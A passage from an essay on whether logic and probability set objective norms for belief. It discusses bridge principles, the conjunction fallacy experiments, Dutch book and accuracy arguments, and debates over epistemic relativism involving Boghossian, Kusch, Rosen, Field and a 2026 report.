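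There are two further difficulties. Every belief has endless trivial consequences, such as "it rained on the second of May or the contractor is a Martian", and nobody ought to spend time believing them all. People can also have good evidence for each of many claims without having good evidence for all of them together. Suppose the client is 99 per cent confident in each of 200 diary entries, and errors in them are independent. The client should then be only about 13 per cent confident that every entry is right. It seems reasonable to believe each entry and to believe that at least one is wrong, although these beliefs can't all be true. Philosophers call this the preface paradox, after an author who stands by every sentence of a book but apologises in the preface for the errors it must contain.

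The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* calls the problem "Harman's challenge". In 2004 John MacFarlane classified the possible answers as "bridge principles", each of which connects a fact about what follows from what to a norm about belief. The principles differ in whether people ought to have a certain attitude, may have it, or only have a reason to have it. They also differ in whether the attitude is believing the conclusion or just not disbelieving it, and in whether the norm applies to the conclusion alone or to the whole combination of beliefs.

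The simplest principle is that if you believe the premises of a valid argument, you ought to believe its conclusion. The blank diary page is a counterexample. A more cautious principle is that you ought not to believe the premises while disbelieving the conclusion. The client can satisfy this one by giving up a premise, and doesn't have to think about Martians. But a client who believes each of the 200 entries and disbelieves that they are all correct still violates it.

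Hartry Field avoids this result by using degrees of confidence. If your uncertainty about a premise is 1 minus your confidence in it, then for a valid argument:

confidence in the conclusion ≥ 1 − (sum of your uncertainties about the premises)

With two diary entries at 0.99 each, the client must be at least 0.98 confident that both are right. With 200 entries, the formula gives a minimum of 1 − 2, or −1, so any level of confidence is allowed and the client has done nothing wrong. In *Is Logic a Normative Discipline?*, MacFarlane (2017) doubts that this principle is part of what "valid" means. Some recent theories of words like "must" define validity in a way that conflicts with the principle, and their defenders don't seem to be merely confused about what "valid" means.

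MacFarlane also describes a simpler connection, which he finds in the work of the logician Gottlob Frege. Frege derived rules for thinking from the laws of logic by adding a separate rule, that people shouldn't judge something to be true when it isn't. But MacFarlane points out that biology also gives us rules in that sense. Rattlesnakes are poisonous, and people ought to be careful with poisonous snakes, so people ought to be careful with rattlesnakes. On this account, logic matters to thinking because thinkers aim at the truth.

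A subjectivist could say that this aim is optional, but it hardly seems optional for the client, who wants to know whether rain stopped the crew. Believing that rain stopped them means taking that to be true, so the client already has a reason to distrust a form of inference that can lead from true premises to a false conclusion.

The argument from fallacies can also work with a weaker bridge than these principles try to provide. Some philosophers suggest starting from invalidity. One such principle might be that you shouldn't treat premises as guaranteeing a conclusion they don't guarantee. The blank page, Martian and preface cases don't refute this principle, because it never requires anyone to believe a conclusion.

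### How much of logic is beyond dispute?

Logicians disagree about which arguments are valid, which may seem to support subjectivism. JC Beall and Greg Restall argue in *Logical Pluralism* (2006) that more than one account of validity is correct. They say that an argument is valid if its conclusion is true in every case where its premises are true, but that "case" has several legitimate meanings. If cases are complete possible worlds, the result is classical logic, the standard kind. If they are stages in the construction of a mathematical proof, the result is intuitionistic logic. If they are situations, which may be incomplete or inconsistent, the result is relevant logic.

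The argument "it rained and it didn't rain, so the contractor is a Martian" is valid in classical logic, because no possible world makes the premise true. It is invalid in relevant logic, because an inconsistent situation could make the premise true without making the contractor a Martian. Intuitionistic logicians reject a different classical inference, from "it is not the case that not P" to "P".

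So whether an argument is valid can depend on which kind of validity someone is asking about, which makes the answer interest-relative. But once the kind is settled, the answer doesn't depend on what anybody accepts. Pluralism also doesn't make the client's inference valid. Ordinary possible worlds count as cases in all three logics, so an argument with true premises and a false conclusion is invalid in all of them.

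A more worrying example concerns modus ponens, the rule that allows you to infer Q from "if P, then Q" and P. It looks as secure as any rule of reasoning, but in 1985 the logician Vann McGee proposed a counterexample. Shortly before the American presidential election of 1980, polls showed the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter. John Anderson, another Republican, was a distant third. McGee considered this argument:

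1. If a Republican wins, then if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will.
2. A Republican will win.
3. Therefore, if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will.

People who had seen the polls had good reason to believe both premises but not the conclusion, because if Reagan didn't win, Carter almost certainly would. Suppose the probabilities were 0.70 for Reagan, 0.28 for Carter and 0.02 for Anderson. The first premise is certain and the second has a probability of 0.72. But the probability that Anderson wins, given that Reagan doesn't, is only 0.02 / 0.30, or about 0.07. Field's principle would require this probability to be at least 0.72.

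Some logicians answer that "if P, then Q" just means "either not P, or Q". The conclusion then means only that Reagan or Anderson will win, which does have a probability of 0.72. This preserves modus ponens, but "if" seems to mean more than that in English. Other defenders of the rule reject the first premise, though it sounds obvious. McGee challenged the rule only for conditionals that contain another conditional, and thought it held for simpler ones.

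McGee's example shows that a very basic rule can be open to serious question, but it doesn't suggest that the rule is a matter of opinion. He and his critics are arguing about whether the premises can ever hold when the conclusion doesn't. Nobody in the dispute thinks that modus ponens is valid for its supporters and invalid for McGee.

### A mistake most people make

Critics of fallacy theory complain that clear examples are hard to find outside textbooks. Psychologists have produced some in experiments, and Tversky and Kahneman (1983) reported the most famous in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. They told students about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They then asked the students whether it is more probable that Linda is a bank teller,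 or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement.

Most people chose the second answer. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second statement can't be true unless the first is. In probability theory, "A and B" is never more probable than A. Tversky and Kahneman called violating this rule the conjunction fallacy. They thought people were judging how closely Linda resembled a typical member of each group, and they tried several ways of making the right answer easier to see.

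| Version of the question | People | Broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable statement | 142 | 85% |
| Rate the probability of each from 1 to 9 | 119 | 82% |
| Say "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" instead of "a bank teller" | 75 | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on, to win $10 | 60 | 56% |
| Rate each statement, after taking several statistics courses | 64 | 36% |

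Experts made the same mistake in their own subject. When 103 hospital doctors answered similar questions about patients, they broke the rule 91 per cent of the time on average. For example, they tended to think that a woman with a blood clot in her lung was more likely to have both shortness of breath and partial paralysis than to have partial paralysis.

In *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, Gigerenzer (1996) objects that the researchers applied the rule without considering how people understood the question. In ordinary English, "probable" can mean "plausible", and the story that Linda is a feminist bank teller is more plausible. Context can also change what a question means. If someone asks whether a dying patient is more likely to die within a week or within a year, a sensible person may answer "within a week" because they take the choice to be between this week and the rest of the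 year.

Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, gave the Linda problem to 18 students in Munich, and 15 of them broke the conjunction rule. The students then explained what "probability" meant in the problem to an imaginary non-native speaker of German. Only 7 of their 39 paraphrases were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 who had broken the rule gave no mathematical paraphrase. A charitable reader might conclude that these students had correctly answered a different question. But the study was small, and students who paraphrase a word after answering may be describing their answer more than their original understanding.

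Ambiguity can't easily explain the bets people made in another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, because the problem contained neither "probable" nor "and". A die had four green faces and two red ones, and people chose a sequence of colours that would win them $25 if it came up during 20 rolls. One option was red, green, red, red, red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The longer sequence can't come up unless the shorter one does, but 65 per cent of the 125 people playing for real money chose the longer one, apparently because its mix of colours was more typical of the die.

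Gigerenzer replies that violations in the dice problem also largely disappear when researchers ask about frequencies, and that in the Linda problem they fall from about 85 per cent to 20 per cent or less. Tversky and Kahneman had seen a similar drop. When they asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 and had had heart attacks, 65 per cent of people gave a higher figure for the second. When they asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25 per cent did.

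The two sides disagree about the cause. Tversky and Kahneman think counting people makes it easier to see that one group is part of the other, while Hertwig and Gigerenzer think "how many" is less ambiguous than "how probable". In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated a study that Hertwig and Kahneman had designed together to settle the matter. They found no support for the ambiguity explanation, though a character sketch of a man called James produced no conjunction effect in the first place.

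Gigerenzer also points out that many statisticians apply probability only to repeated events, and the question about Linda concerns a single case. Vranas (2000), in *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky*, replies that people still have degrees of confidence about single events, even if statisticians don't call these probabilities. Some degrees of confidence are clearly unreasonable, such as being highly confident both that Linda is a bank teller and that she isn't. Expert disagreement about the right norm doesn't show that there isn't one, just as disagreement about whether black holes exist wouldn't show that there is no fact about whether they do.

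Gigerenzer (2001) answered that Vranas was still trying to defend norms that apply regardless of a problem's content. He is right that content matters when we interpret what people meant. But if they meant that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, they were wrong whatever the facts about Linda.

### Do people change their answers?

A reflective subjectivist cares what people think after hearing the case for the rule. Tversky and Kahneman similarly define a judgement as a fallacy if most people who make it would agree, after a suitable explanation, that they had made a real error of thought and should have known better.

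Many people seem to agree. When 24 doctors learned of their errors, they didn't defend their answers, and most appeared surprised and dismayed. Most of the students didn't defend theirs either. One student accepted the rule and then explained, "I thought you only asked for my opinion."

*Debiasing System 1* (Boissin, Caparos and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a short explanation has lasting effects. Participants answered conjunction problems and problems in which people ignore how common something is, first quickly under pressure and then after reflection. In one problem of the second kind, a brave person comes from a group of 996 businessmen and 4 firemen. After training, most participants got the problems right even in their quick answers, and the improvement lasted at least two months. In the study of firemen-type problems, 35 of the 40 trained people who got a final test problem right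 could also justify their answer, so they hadn't merely learned which answer the researchers wanted. But *Boosting debiasing* notes that a sizeable group is still biased after a single training session.

People sometimes prefer the wrong argument even after reading the right one. Tversky and Kahneman showed 58 students two arguments about Linda. According to the first, she is more likely to be a bank teller than a feminist bank teller, because all feminist bank tellers are bank tellers. According to the second, she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller, because she resembles a feminist more than a bank teller. The second argument persuaded 65 per cent of them. When 88 students read a similar pair of arguments about the die, 76 per cent chose the correct one.

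This is awkward for reflective subjectivism. The same rule of probability applies to both problems, but whether people accept it after considering an argument depends on whether the problem is about Linda or a die. The subjectivist could say that the 58 students hadn't reflected enough, but would then have to say how much reflection is enough without assuming that the conjunction rule is correct. Some psychologists have proposed that the better norm is the one people tend to accept as they come to understand it. In *The understanding/acceptance principle*, Hardman (2001) finds little evidence that anyone can successfully use this principle to choose between norms.

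### What breaking the rule costs

Philosophers have tried to justify the rules of probability without relying on what people accept. One approach treats degrees of confidence as betting prices. Suppose someone is 30% confident that Linda is a feminist bank teller and 20% confident that she is a bank teller. They should be willing to pay £0.30 for a bet that pays £1 if she is a feminist bank teller, and to sell, for £0.20, a bet that costs them £1 if she is a bank teller. After both deals they are £0.10 down.

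If Linda is a feminist bank teller, they receive £1 on the first bet and owe £1 on the second, so they are still £0.10 down. If she isn't a bank teller, neither bet pays out and they are again £0.10 down. If she is a bank teller but not a feminist, they owe £1 and receive nothing, so they lose £1.10. They therefore lose at least £0.10 in every case, and they could have worked this out before making either bet.

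An obvious objection is that people can refuse to bet, and few of us know a bookmaker who could exploit our beliefs about Linda. Vranas accepts that the argument shows only that people with such beliefs can lose money, not that they will. He suggests that this possibility is still a sign that something is wrong with their beliefs, as if they had put two prices on the same thing.

A second approach, from James Joyce (1998), doesn't involve money. It measures how far someone's confidence is from the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. A common measure adds up the squares of these gaps, so a lower score is better. The table compares the original confidences with a revised pair, 0.25 in each claim, which obeys the conjunction rule.

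| What Linda is | Score for 0.30 and 0.20 | Score for 0.25 and 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| A feminist bank teller | 1.130 | 1.125 |
| A bank teller but not a feminist | 0.730 | 0.625 |
| Not a bank teller | 0.130 | 0.125 |

The revised pair is closer to the truth in every case. Joyce proved that whenever someone's degrees of confidence break the rules of probability, some alternative set that obeys the rules would be more accurate however things turned out, provided that the measure of accuracy meets certain conditions. Critics can question those conditions. If you add up the gaps without squaring them, the revised pair is more accurate only when Linda is a bank teller but not a feminist, and it ties with the original in the other two cases.

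Both approaches presuppose a goal, either avoiding needless losses or being accurate. Someone who cared about neither goal would have no reason here to revise their confidence, but their indifference wouldn't make the original pair any more accurate. People who ask whether rain caused a delay, or what Linda does for a living, normally want an answer close to the truth. The conjunction rule is an objective standard for them because breaking it takes them further from what they want, whether or not they accept the rule.

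A relativist can agree with all of this, because the rules of probability limit how people may combine their degrees of confidence but not what they may treat as evidence. Suppose one neighbour is 90 per cent confident that it rained on the second of May because a gauge recorded rain, and another, because of a dream, is 90 per cent confident that it didn't. As long as each is 10 per cent confident of the opposite, no bookmaker could be certain of making money from either of them alone.

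## Epistemic relativism

The neighbour with the rain gauge and the neighbour with the dream disagree about the weather on the second of May and about what counts as evidence of rain. According to epistemic relativists, each neighbour may be justified by their own rules, and neither set of rules is the correct one.

Paul Boghossian, one of the view's best-known critics, gave an influential statement of it in *Fear of Knowledge* (2006). Boghossian (2007), in *The Case against Epistemic Relativism*, repeats its three claims, which are roughly these:

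1. There are no absolute facts about which beliefs a piece of evidence justifies.
2. So if people who say "this evidence justifies that belief" are to have any chance of being right, they must mean that it does so according to the epistemic system they accept.
3. There are many fundamentally different epistemic systems, and nothing makes any of them more correct than the others.

Epistemic relativists compare justification to motion. A passenger sitting on a train is moving relative to the track and still relative to the seat, and there is no further fact about whether the passenger is really moving. Relativists also need to claim that no system of justification is uniquely right, because someone could agree that justification always depends on a system but hold that only one system is right.

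In *Epistemic Relativism*, Boghossian lists three things that attract people to the view. First, facts about what everyone ought to believe seem strange, because it is hard to see what in the world could make them facts. Second, it is hard to defend a basic rule of reasoning without relying on it. Third, history and anthropology seem to provide real examples of people who reasoned by other rules.

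Boghossian also says that relativists consider all systems "equally valid". Kusch, in *Relativism in the Sociology of Scientific Knowledge Revisited*, objects that leading relativists have repeatedly denied this. The sociologists Barry Barnes and David Bloor, for example, ask only that researchers look for the local causes that make any belief credible, whether it is true or false. Kusch's objection is fair, but Barnes and Bloor also deny that there are any "context-free or super-cultural norms of rationality", which is enough to make them relativists in the sense used here.

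### Bellarmine and the Bible

People who share all their basic rules can still reach different conclusions because they have different background beliefs. Suppose the dreaming neighbour has kept a diary and thinks most of their past dreams matched the weather. The neighbour is then following the ordinary rule of trusting what has proved reliable, and checking the diary could show that they are wrong. They have a rival system only if they would trust dreams without any such support. Boghossian calls a rule fundamental if it doesn't rest on other rules, and counts a system as a genuine alternative only if at least one of its fundamental rules is different.

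The most discussed example is the dispute between Galileo and Cardinal Robert Bellarmine. Galileo used his telescope observations to argue that the Earth moves around the Sun. Bellarmine thought this contradicted the Bible. Boghossian repeats a story that Bellarmine refused to look through the telescope, but MacFarlane points out that Boghossian's own source contradicts it.

Richard Rorty argued in 1979 that Galileo and Cardinal Bellarmine had different "grids" for deciding what counted as evidence about the planets. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology and Relativism* describes an argument for relativism based on this case, which Harvey Siegel calls "No Neutrality, Therefore Relativism". Its premise is that a dispute can have a non-relative answer only if a neutral standard is available to settle it. This premise is doubtful, because one side can be right even when the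 two sides have no agreed way to settle the question.

Boghossian denies that Bellarmine had a rival system at all:

1. Bellarmine trusted his eyes, past experience and deduction, even when he was reading the Bible and working out what it implied.
2. He trusted his eyes about the heavens too, for example when he saw that the moon was half full.
3. If he had also treated Scripture as a fundamental source about the heavens, he would have been drawing an arbitrary line between cases, and his system would have been incoherent.
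4. It is more charitable to suppose that he thought he had ordinary evidence that the Bible was the word of God.
5. Therefore, his fundamental rules were the same as ours.

Kusch and MacFarlane both attack the third step. Kusch replies that the line wasn't arbitrary. According to the physics of the time, different laws governed the Earth and the heavens, so it made sense that people might need different sources to learn about them. Nobody could observe the Earth's motion or prove it by the standards of the day. The phases of Venus that Galileo saw refuted Ptolemy's system, but they fitted Tycho Brahe's, in which the planets circle the Sun and the Sun circles a motionless Earth.

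MacFarlane objects more generally that most rules of evidence justify a belief only if nothing outweighs them, so they can conflict without making a system incoherent. A stick in water looks bent, but experience of sticks and water outweighs that appearance. Someone could likewise treat Scripture as one fundamental source among several and weigh it against the others.

These replies show only that Bellarmine could have had a coherent rival system. Kusch's history even makes him seem less alien, since it gives him reasons we can recognise. Bellarmine also wrote in 1615 that if someone truly demonstrated that the Earth moved, it would be better to say we had misunderstood the Bible than to call the demonstrated claim false, but he doubted that anyone could demonstrate it.

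Differences in background belief can explain much of the disagreement between Galileo and Bellarmine. Suppose an observation is twenty times as probable if the Earth moves as it is if the Earth stands still. Someone who starts with a probability of 0.5 that it moves should end at about 0.95, while someone who starts at 0.01 should end at only about 0.17. MacFarlane suggests that Bellarmine was in something like the second position because he was already confident in the Bible and in a certain reading of it. If that confidence rested on evidence, he and Galileo differed only in background beliefs. If it was an article of faith, it is hard to say whether it was a very firm belief or a separate rule, and the historical record may not settle this.

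### The Azande and their oracle

The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard described a stranger way of gathering evidence in *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* (1937). The Azande, a people of central Africa, consulted an oracle by giving poison to a chicken and asking it a question, such as whether a certain man had bewitched someone. The chicken's death meant one answer and its survival the other. They then checked the answer with a second chicken, reversing the meanings of death and survival. The verdict was clear only if one bird died and the other lived.

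If all the birds had the same chance of dying, and each death was independent of the other bird's and of the question, at least half of these pairs would have given contradictory answers. The Azande knew that contradictions happened and explained them by saying that someone might have gathered the wrong poison or broken a taboo, or that witchcraft might have interfered.

The case became famous in philosophy because of an apparent contradiction in Zande beliefs. The Azande believed that a male witch passed witchcraft on to all his sons, and that the men of a clan were all related through the male line. It seems to follow that if one man is a witch, so are all the men in his clan. According to Evans-Pritchard, the Azande saw the sense of this argument but didn't accept its conclusion. In practice they suspected only a witch's close relatives.

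Peter Winch, in *Understanding a Primitive Society* (1964), argued that Europeans who press this contradiction misunderstand what the beliefs are for. The Azande were not building a scientific theory of witchcraft, so they had no reason to follow its implications that far. But if Winch is right, the Azande consulted oracles to decide how to live with their neighbours, not to find out what causes misfortune. They would then be a poor example of a rival epistemic system, because they were not trying to answer the scientist's question.

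Other philosophers think that the Azande were using ordinary logic. Timm Triplett argued this in *Azande Logic Versus Western Logic?* (1988), a reply to Bloor. Some of the best evidence comes from Evans-Pritchard, who reports that when a man was proved to be a witch, his relatives might say that he was a bastard and so not really of their clan. They reasoned that if he were their kinsman, they would be witches too, and since they weren't witches, he wasn't their kinsman. This argument is valid, and someone content with a contradiction would not need it. The Azande also looked for an explanation when the oracle gave contradictory answers, which suggests that they rejected contradictions.

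So the difference doesn't seem to lie in logic. It doesn't seem to lie in a rule of evidence either, because the Azande thought they had reasons to trust the oracle. They believed the poison had a special power, checked its verdicts, and blamed particular faults when it failed, much as a surveyor might blame a leaking gauge. They seem instead to have held a mistaken belief about an instrument and protected it with too many excuses. They also knew about ordinary causes. When a granary fell on people sitting in its shade, they knew that termites had eaten the supports. They used witchcraft to answer a different question, namely why it fell just when those people were sitting there.

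### The white bears

In the early 1930s, the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria interviewed villagers in Central Asia, many of whom had never been to school. He told them that all bears in the Far North, where there is snow, are white, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the Far North. Then he asked what colour the bears there are. Some people declined to answer because they had never been there. One man said he had seen only a black bear, but might believe an old man who had seen a white one. People with even a little schooling usually gave the expected answer.

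Luria took this as evidence that schooling and new ways of working had changed how people reason. But refusing to answer doesn't mean using a different rule of logic. The man wouldn't take a stranger's word about bears and was more willing to trust an eyewitness. A person can doubt an argument's first premise in this way and still accept that the argument is valid.

Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole later did similar research in Liberia. Scribner describes a Kpelle farmer who heard that all Kpelle men are rice farmers and that Mr Smith isn't a rice farmer. Asked whether Mr Smith was a Kpelle man, the farmer said he couldn't answer because he had never met him. When pressed, he explained that it is hard to answer a question about someone you don't know. Scribner noticed that this was a good deductive argument whose premises came from the farmer's own experience.

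In *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981), Scribner and Cole studied the Vai, who have their own script and usually learn it outside school. People who had been to school were more likely to justify their answers from the premises alone, but knowing the Vai script made little difference. This suggests that schools teach people to accept, for the sake of the question, whatever premises the questioner supplies. The difference here lies more in what people think they are supposed to do with the question than in their rules of inference or their beliefs about its subject.

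None of the three cases clearly shows people with different fundamental rules. That is a problem for relativists who appeal to history and anthropology, but it doesn't refute relativism, because a rival system could be possible even if nobody had ever used one.

### Does relativism refute itself?

Philosophers since Plato have accused relativists of refuting themselves. Maurin, in *What’s Wrong with Global Cognitive Relativism?*, sets out the usual argument against the broader view that all truths are relative:

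1. The claim that all truths are relative is itself either absolutely or only relatively true.
2. If it is absolutely true, then not all truths are relative, so it is false.
3. If it is only relatively true, then it doesn't rule out the absolutist's view, and relativists have no reason to prefer their own.

Boghossian opposes relativism, but he thinks this quick argument against it fails at the third step. There might be some theory that everyone, absolutists included, would benefit from accepting, and relativism might be true relative to that theory. Relativists would then have a reason to recommend relativism to everyone without calling it absolutely true.

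He argues instead that if all truths are relative, then "there have been dinosaurs" must mean that according to a theory we accept, there have been dinosaurs. But that is also only relatively true, so it must mean that according to a theory we accept, there is a theory we accept according to which there have been dinosaurs. This goes on forever, and nobody can understand an infinitely long claim.

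Maurin replies that relativists can separate what a sentence means from what makes it true. "There have been dinosaurs" can mean just that, even if its truth depends on another truth, which depends on another, and so on. The result is infinitely many truths, each with a finite meaning, which is not obviously a problem. She thinks the old argument may be the better one. As Peter van Inwagen points out, it is easy to see how believing that lions eat meat is useful, but hard to see what practical difference believing in relativism would make.

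Epistemic relativism is narrower than relativism about truth, because it makes justification relative but may not make truth relative. Its defenders have to say whether their belief in relativism is justified absolutely or only by their own system. If they say absolutely, they have made an exception for their own theory. If they say only by their own system, an absolutist may be justified by another system in rejecting relativism. Admitting this is awkward for someone arguing for relativism, but it isn't a contradiction.

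### Can a relativist accept any rules?

Boghossian's more original objection concerns the rules that make up an epistemic system. One of the first neighbour's rules might be that if a working gauge records rain, people are justified in believing that it rained. Relativists say that no claim of the form "this evidence justifies that belief" is simply true. The rule is a more general claim of the same kind, so they can't call it simply true either. It is then hard to see how relativists can accept their own system, since accepting a rule seems to mean believing it.

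The rules may be incomplete rather than false, like "Tom is taller than". But nobody can believe an incomplete sentence, and it is unclear how anything could follow from one. Or the rules may be commands, such as "If the gauge records rain, believe that it rained!", which people can accept without calling them true. Gideon Rosen's *The Case against Epistemic Relativism* (2007) explores how a "dogged relativist" might respond by combining these ideas. On this view, the rules are incomplete claims, and to accept them is to commit yourself to the matching commands.

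One of Boghossian's two main objections to commands is that a command requires something, while many judgements about evidence only permit a belief. A dry lawn may make it reasonable to believe that it didn't rain, but you needn't form any belief about whether it rained. Rosen suggests the command "believe it or suspend judgement", but even that requires you to consider the question.

The other objection seems more serious. Relativists need to explain what makes a command a rule of evidence rather than a moral rule or practical advice. Rosen answers that people accept such a command because they think it leads to true beliefs, and are committed to dropping it if they find that it doesn't. But then a command is correct, in an obvious sense, if it really does lead to true beliefs. If the gauge rule does so and the dream rule doesn't, the gauge rule is more correct, and the relativist can no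 longer claim that no system is more correct than another.

Ram Neta's *In Defense of Epistemic Relativism* (2007) proposes a different solution, in which each rule refers to the system it belongs to. The gauge rule then amounts to "according to this very system, a gauge reading justifies belief in rain". The relativist can believe this, because it is true and doesn't claim that the reading justifies anything absolutely. Boghossian replies that "according to this very system, a dream justifies belief in dry weather" is just as true, so by the same reasoning people should accept every system at once. Neta compares his view to grammar, where a string of sounds may be grammatical in one language and not in another. Boghossian answers that sounds by themselves are neither grammatical nor ungrammatical, just as moving a piece of wood is neither legal nor illegal until it is a move in some game.

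### Relative truth

Wright (2008), in *Fear of relativism?*, thinks Boghossian has misdescribed epistemic relativism. Judging by a standard is different from judging what a standard requires. When the first neighbour says that the gauge reading justifies a belief in rain, they are using their rules, not reporting what those rules require. A relativist should therefore leave the neighbour's sentence as it is and say that it is true relative to some standards and false relative to others.

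This avoids putting the system into the meaning of the sentence, but Wright thinks it creates a new problem. If ordinary judgements about evidence are only relatively true, the rules behind them must be too. They can't always be true relative to further rules, because that would require an endless series of rules. So some must be true relative to the system they belong to. Suppose someone with no view about dreams is wondering whether to accept the dream rule. Relativists say this person is free to accept it. But the person's present system doesn't contain the rule, so the rule isn't true relative to that system, and the person seems to have a reason to reject it.

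Kusch answers that a rule is relatively false only if the rest of the system counts against it. If the system counts neither for nor against it, the community has to decide whether to adopt the rule, for example by asking whether it would make inquiry easier or fit the community's values. Kusch also accepts that standards rest on earlier standards without end. He sees this as an ordinary fact about history, in which each generation starts from the precedents it finds.

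Kusch's answer seems to show that relativism can survive this objection. But Wright also points out that talk of relative truth adds little. The important idea is that people are rationally free to accept or reject the most basic standards. Philosophers who don't call themselves relativists have defended that idea too, and the case for or against it doesn't depend on the meaning of "true".

### What happens to "should"

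People who say that evidence justifies a belief are recommending the belief, or at least approving of it. Boghossian's third objection is that relativists can't explain this. "According to the Zande system, the chicken's death justifies believing that he is a witch" only describes the system, so someone who thinks the oracle is useless can agree with it.

Rosen replies that such a description can have force for people who accept the system, because anyone who accepts a command has a reason to obey it. Boghossian doubts this, because a man who accepts the command to kill everyone with fair hair has no reason to obey it. Rosen could claim only that people shouldn't accept a command and then disobey it, but the man can satisfy that principle by ceasing to accept the command.

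Kusch's reply is better. He denies that relativists have to translate "the evidence justifies the belief" into a remark about a system. They can keep using the ordinary sentence to recommend beliefs, since a sentence's use doesn't reveal the speaker's philosophical views. This leaves open why anyone outside the community should take the recommendation seriously, and a relativist may answer that they needn't.

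Boghossian uses table manners to explain how some rules can have force even though they differ between places. Slurping noodles is rude in some countries and polite in others. A parent who tells a child "that's rude here" gives the child a reason to stop, because both accept the absolute rule that people should follow local table manners. A moderate relativist about evidence could similarly hold that a few absolute rules give different results for people with different starting points.

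Boghossian considers this moderate view coherent, and cites the Bayesian view that people may start with any probabilities they like. But he thinks it is implausible, because it would make the craziest beliefs justified for someone with crazy enough starting probabilities. Relativists who adopt it also lose their best arguments, since anyone who accepts one absolute rule can no longer object that such rules are too strange to exist or impossible to know. MacFarlane replies that there is a different reason to hold the moderate view. Rules such as "believe a generalisation once you have seen enough instances" leave open how many instances are enough, which depends on what else a person believes.

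Boghossian's own absolutism is also demanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a single correct set of epistemic principles binds all rational agents. Someone could reject this view and still think that some rules, such as trusting the dream, are mistaken no matter who accepts them.

### Better rules without correct ones

Hartry Field takes a position between relativism and absolutism. In *Epistemology without metaphysics* (2009), he denies that epistemic norms can be correct or incorrect in any straightforward sense. But he thinks some norms are better than others relative to people's goals, and doubts that there is a best set. A later article, *Epistemology from an Evaluativist Perspective*, discusses how people can revise even their most basic practices on such a view.

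Suppose both neighbours want accurate beliefs about the weather. Over a hundred days, the gauge rule gives the right answer on 95 and the dream rule on 55. The gauge rule is better for their purpose, even if the dreamer never accepts it. But there may be no single best rule. A cautious person may prefer a third rule that gives an answer on only 60 of the days but is never wrong, while someone who needs an answer every morning may prefer the gauge.

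Field's view therefore gives up the idea of correct rules but keeps much of what people want from an objective standard, because whether a rule serves a goal doesn't depend on whether anybody accepts the rule. The standard is relative to people's interests, so the neighbours can settle much of their dispute if they share an interest in the weather. They still need some rule to count how often each method was right, and Field acknowledges that people have to use epistemic norms to gather the facts by which they evaluate those norms. For example, a dreamer who checks dreams against other dreams may conclude that the dreams were always right.

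An absolutist can reply that truth is hardly an optional goal for someone asking whether it rained. But this leaves open how to balance finding truths against avoiding errors, and Field's doubt that any set of norms is best is most plausible on that question.

### The dispute of 2026

In April 2026, a committee of ten scholars, led by Boghossian and including Rosen, submitted a report commissioned by the heads of two American universities. Most of *Report on the State of Scholarship in the Humanities* (Boghossian, Appiah and colleagues, 2026) is about academic standards, but the committee also claims that the intellectual case against relativism about knowledge is "overwhelming".

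The committee uses "relativism" in a special sense, to mean the position that there is no objective knowledge or objective fact, and that reasons for a view always depend on values and interests that have nothing to do with evidence. It argues that nobody can consistently believe this. A relativist with progressive values would have to admit that people with conservative values may be entitled to reject both climate science and relativism. The committee concludes that relativism might not contradict itself, but is "pragmatically self-refuting", meaning that its supporters couldn't coherently endorse it in full generality.

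This is close to the quick argument that Boghossian had rejected twenty years earlier, but it works better here. He had allowed that relativists might recommend their view on the grounds that everyone would benefit from accepting it. If justification depends on values that people don't share, relativists can't assume that everyone has such a reason.

The philosopher Brian Leiter challenged the word "overwhelming". In *Boghossian Report, Appiah, and relativism, redux*, he names three major analytic philosophers, W. V. Quine, Rudolf Carnap and Field, whose work seems to support some kind of epistemic relativism. Quine wrote that physical objects and Homer's gods differ "only in degree" in their epistemological footing, and many readers think his reasons for preferring physical objects were practical. Carnap held that people choose a linguistic framework, such as one for talking about chairs,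 on practical grounds. Kwame Anthony Appiah, a committee member, had answered that none of the three thought reasons for belief depend on politics, but Leiter hadn't claimed that they did.

Boghossian then said that the committee was criticising only the view that standards of evidence always depend on background political or moral values. He added that "moral" could probably be dropped too, and that using "pragmatic" to mean "political" may have been unwise. Leiter agreed that this narrower target made Quine, Carnap and Field irrelevant. It also makes the claim about an overwhelming case much easier to defend, but much less interesting to someone who wants to know whether any epistemic system is correct.

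Jason Stanley raised a different objection in *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005), arguing that whether people know something can depend on what is at stake. Someone who remembers that a bank was open on a Saturday may know that it will be open this Saturday if little depends on it, but not if a friend will miss a rent payment by going on the wrong day. Because the stakes can be political, Stanley thinks his view makes knowledge depend partly on politics.

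Boghossian replied in *On the Subordination of Scholarship to Politics* (The Philosophers' Magazine, 2026). Even if Stanley is right, he says, higher stakes only raise the amount of evidence a belief needs. They don't favour one conclusion over its rival, as political values would on the view the committee rejects. That doesn't always hold, because one mistake can be worse than the other. Wrongly believing that a roof will bear a roofer's weight is worse than wrongly believing that it won't, so the first belief may need stronger evidence. On Stanley's simplest model, though, stakes affect only how much support is enough, as in Lawlor's bird count. They don't affect how strongly a test of the beams supports either conclusion.

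Stanley replied that this was only a "toy model". On other versions of his view, practical interests also affect how confident people should be, or even what evidence they have. Boghossian doesn't address these versions in his answer, though he could still ask whether Stanley thinks the arguments for his theory support it only for people who share his politics.

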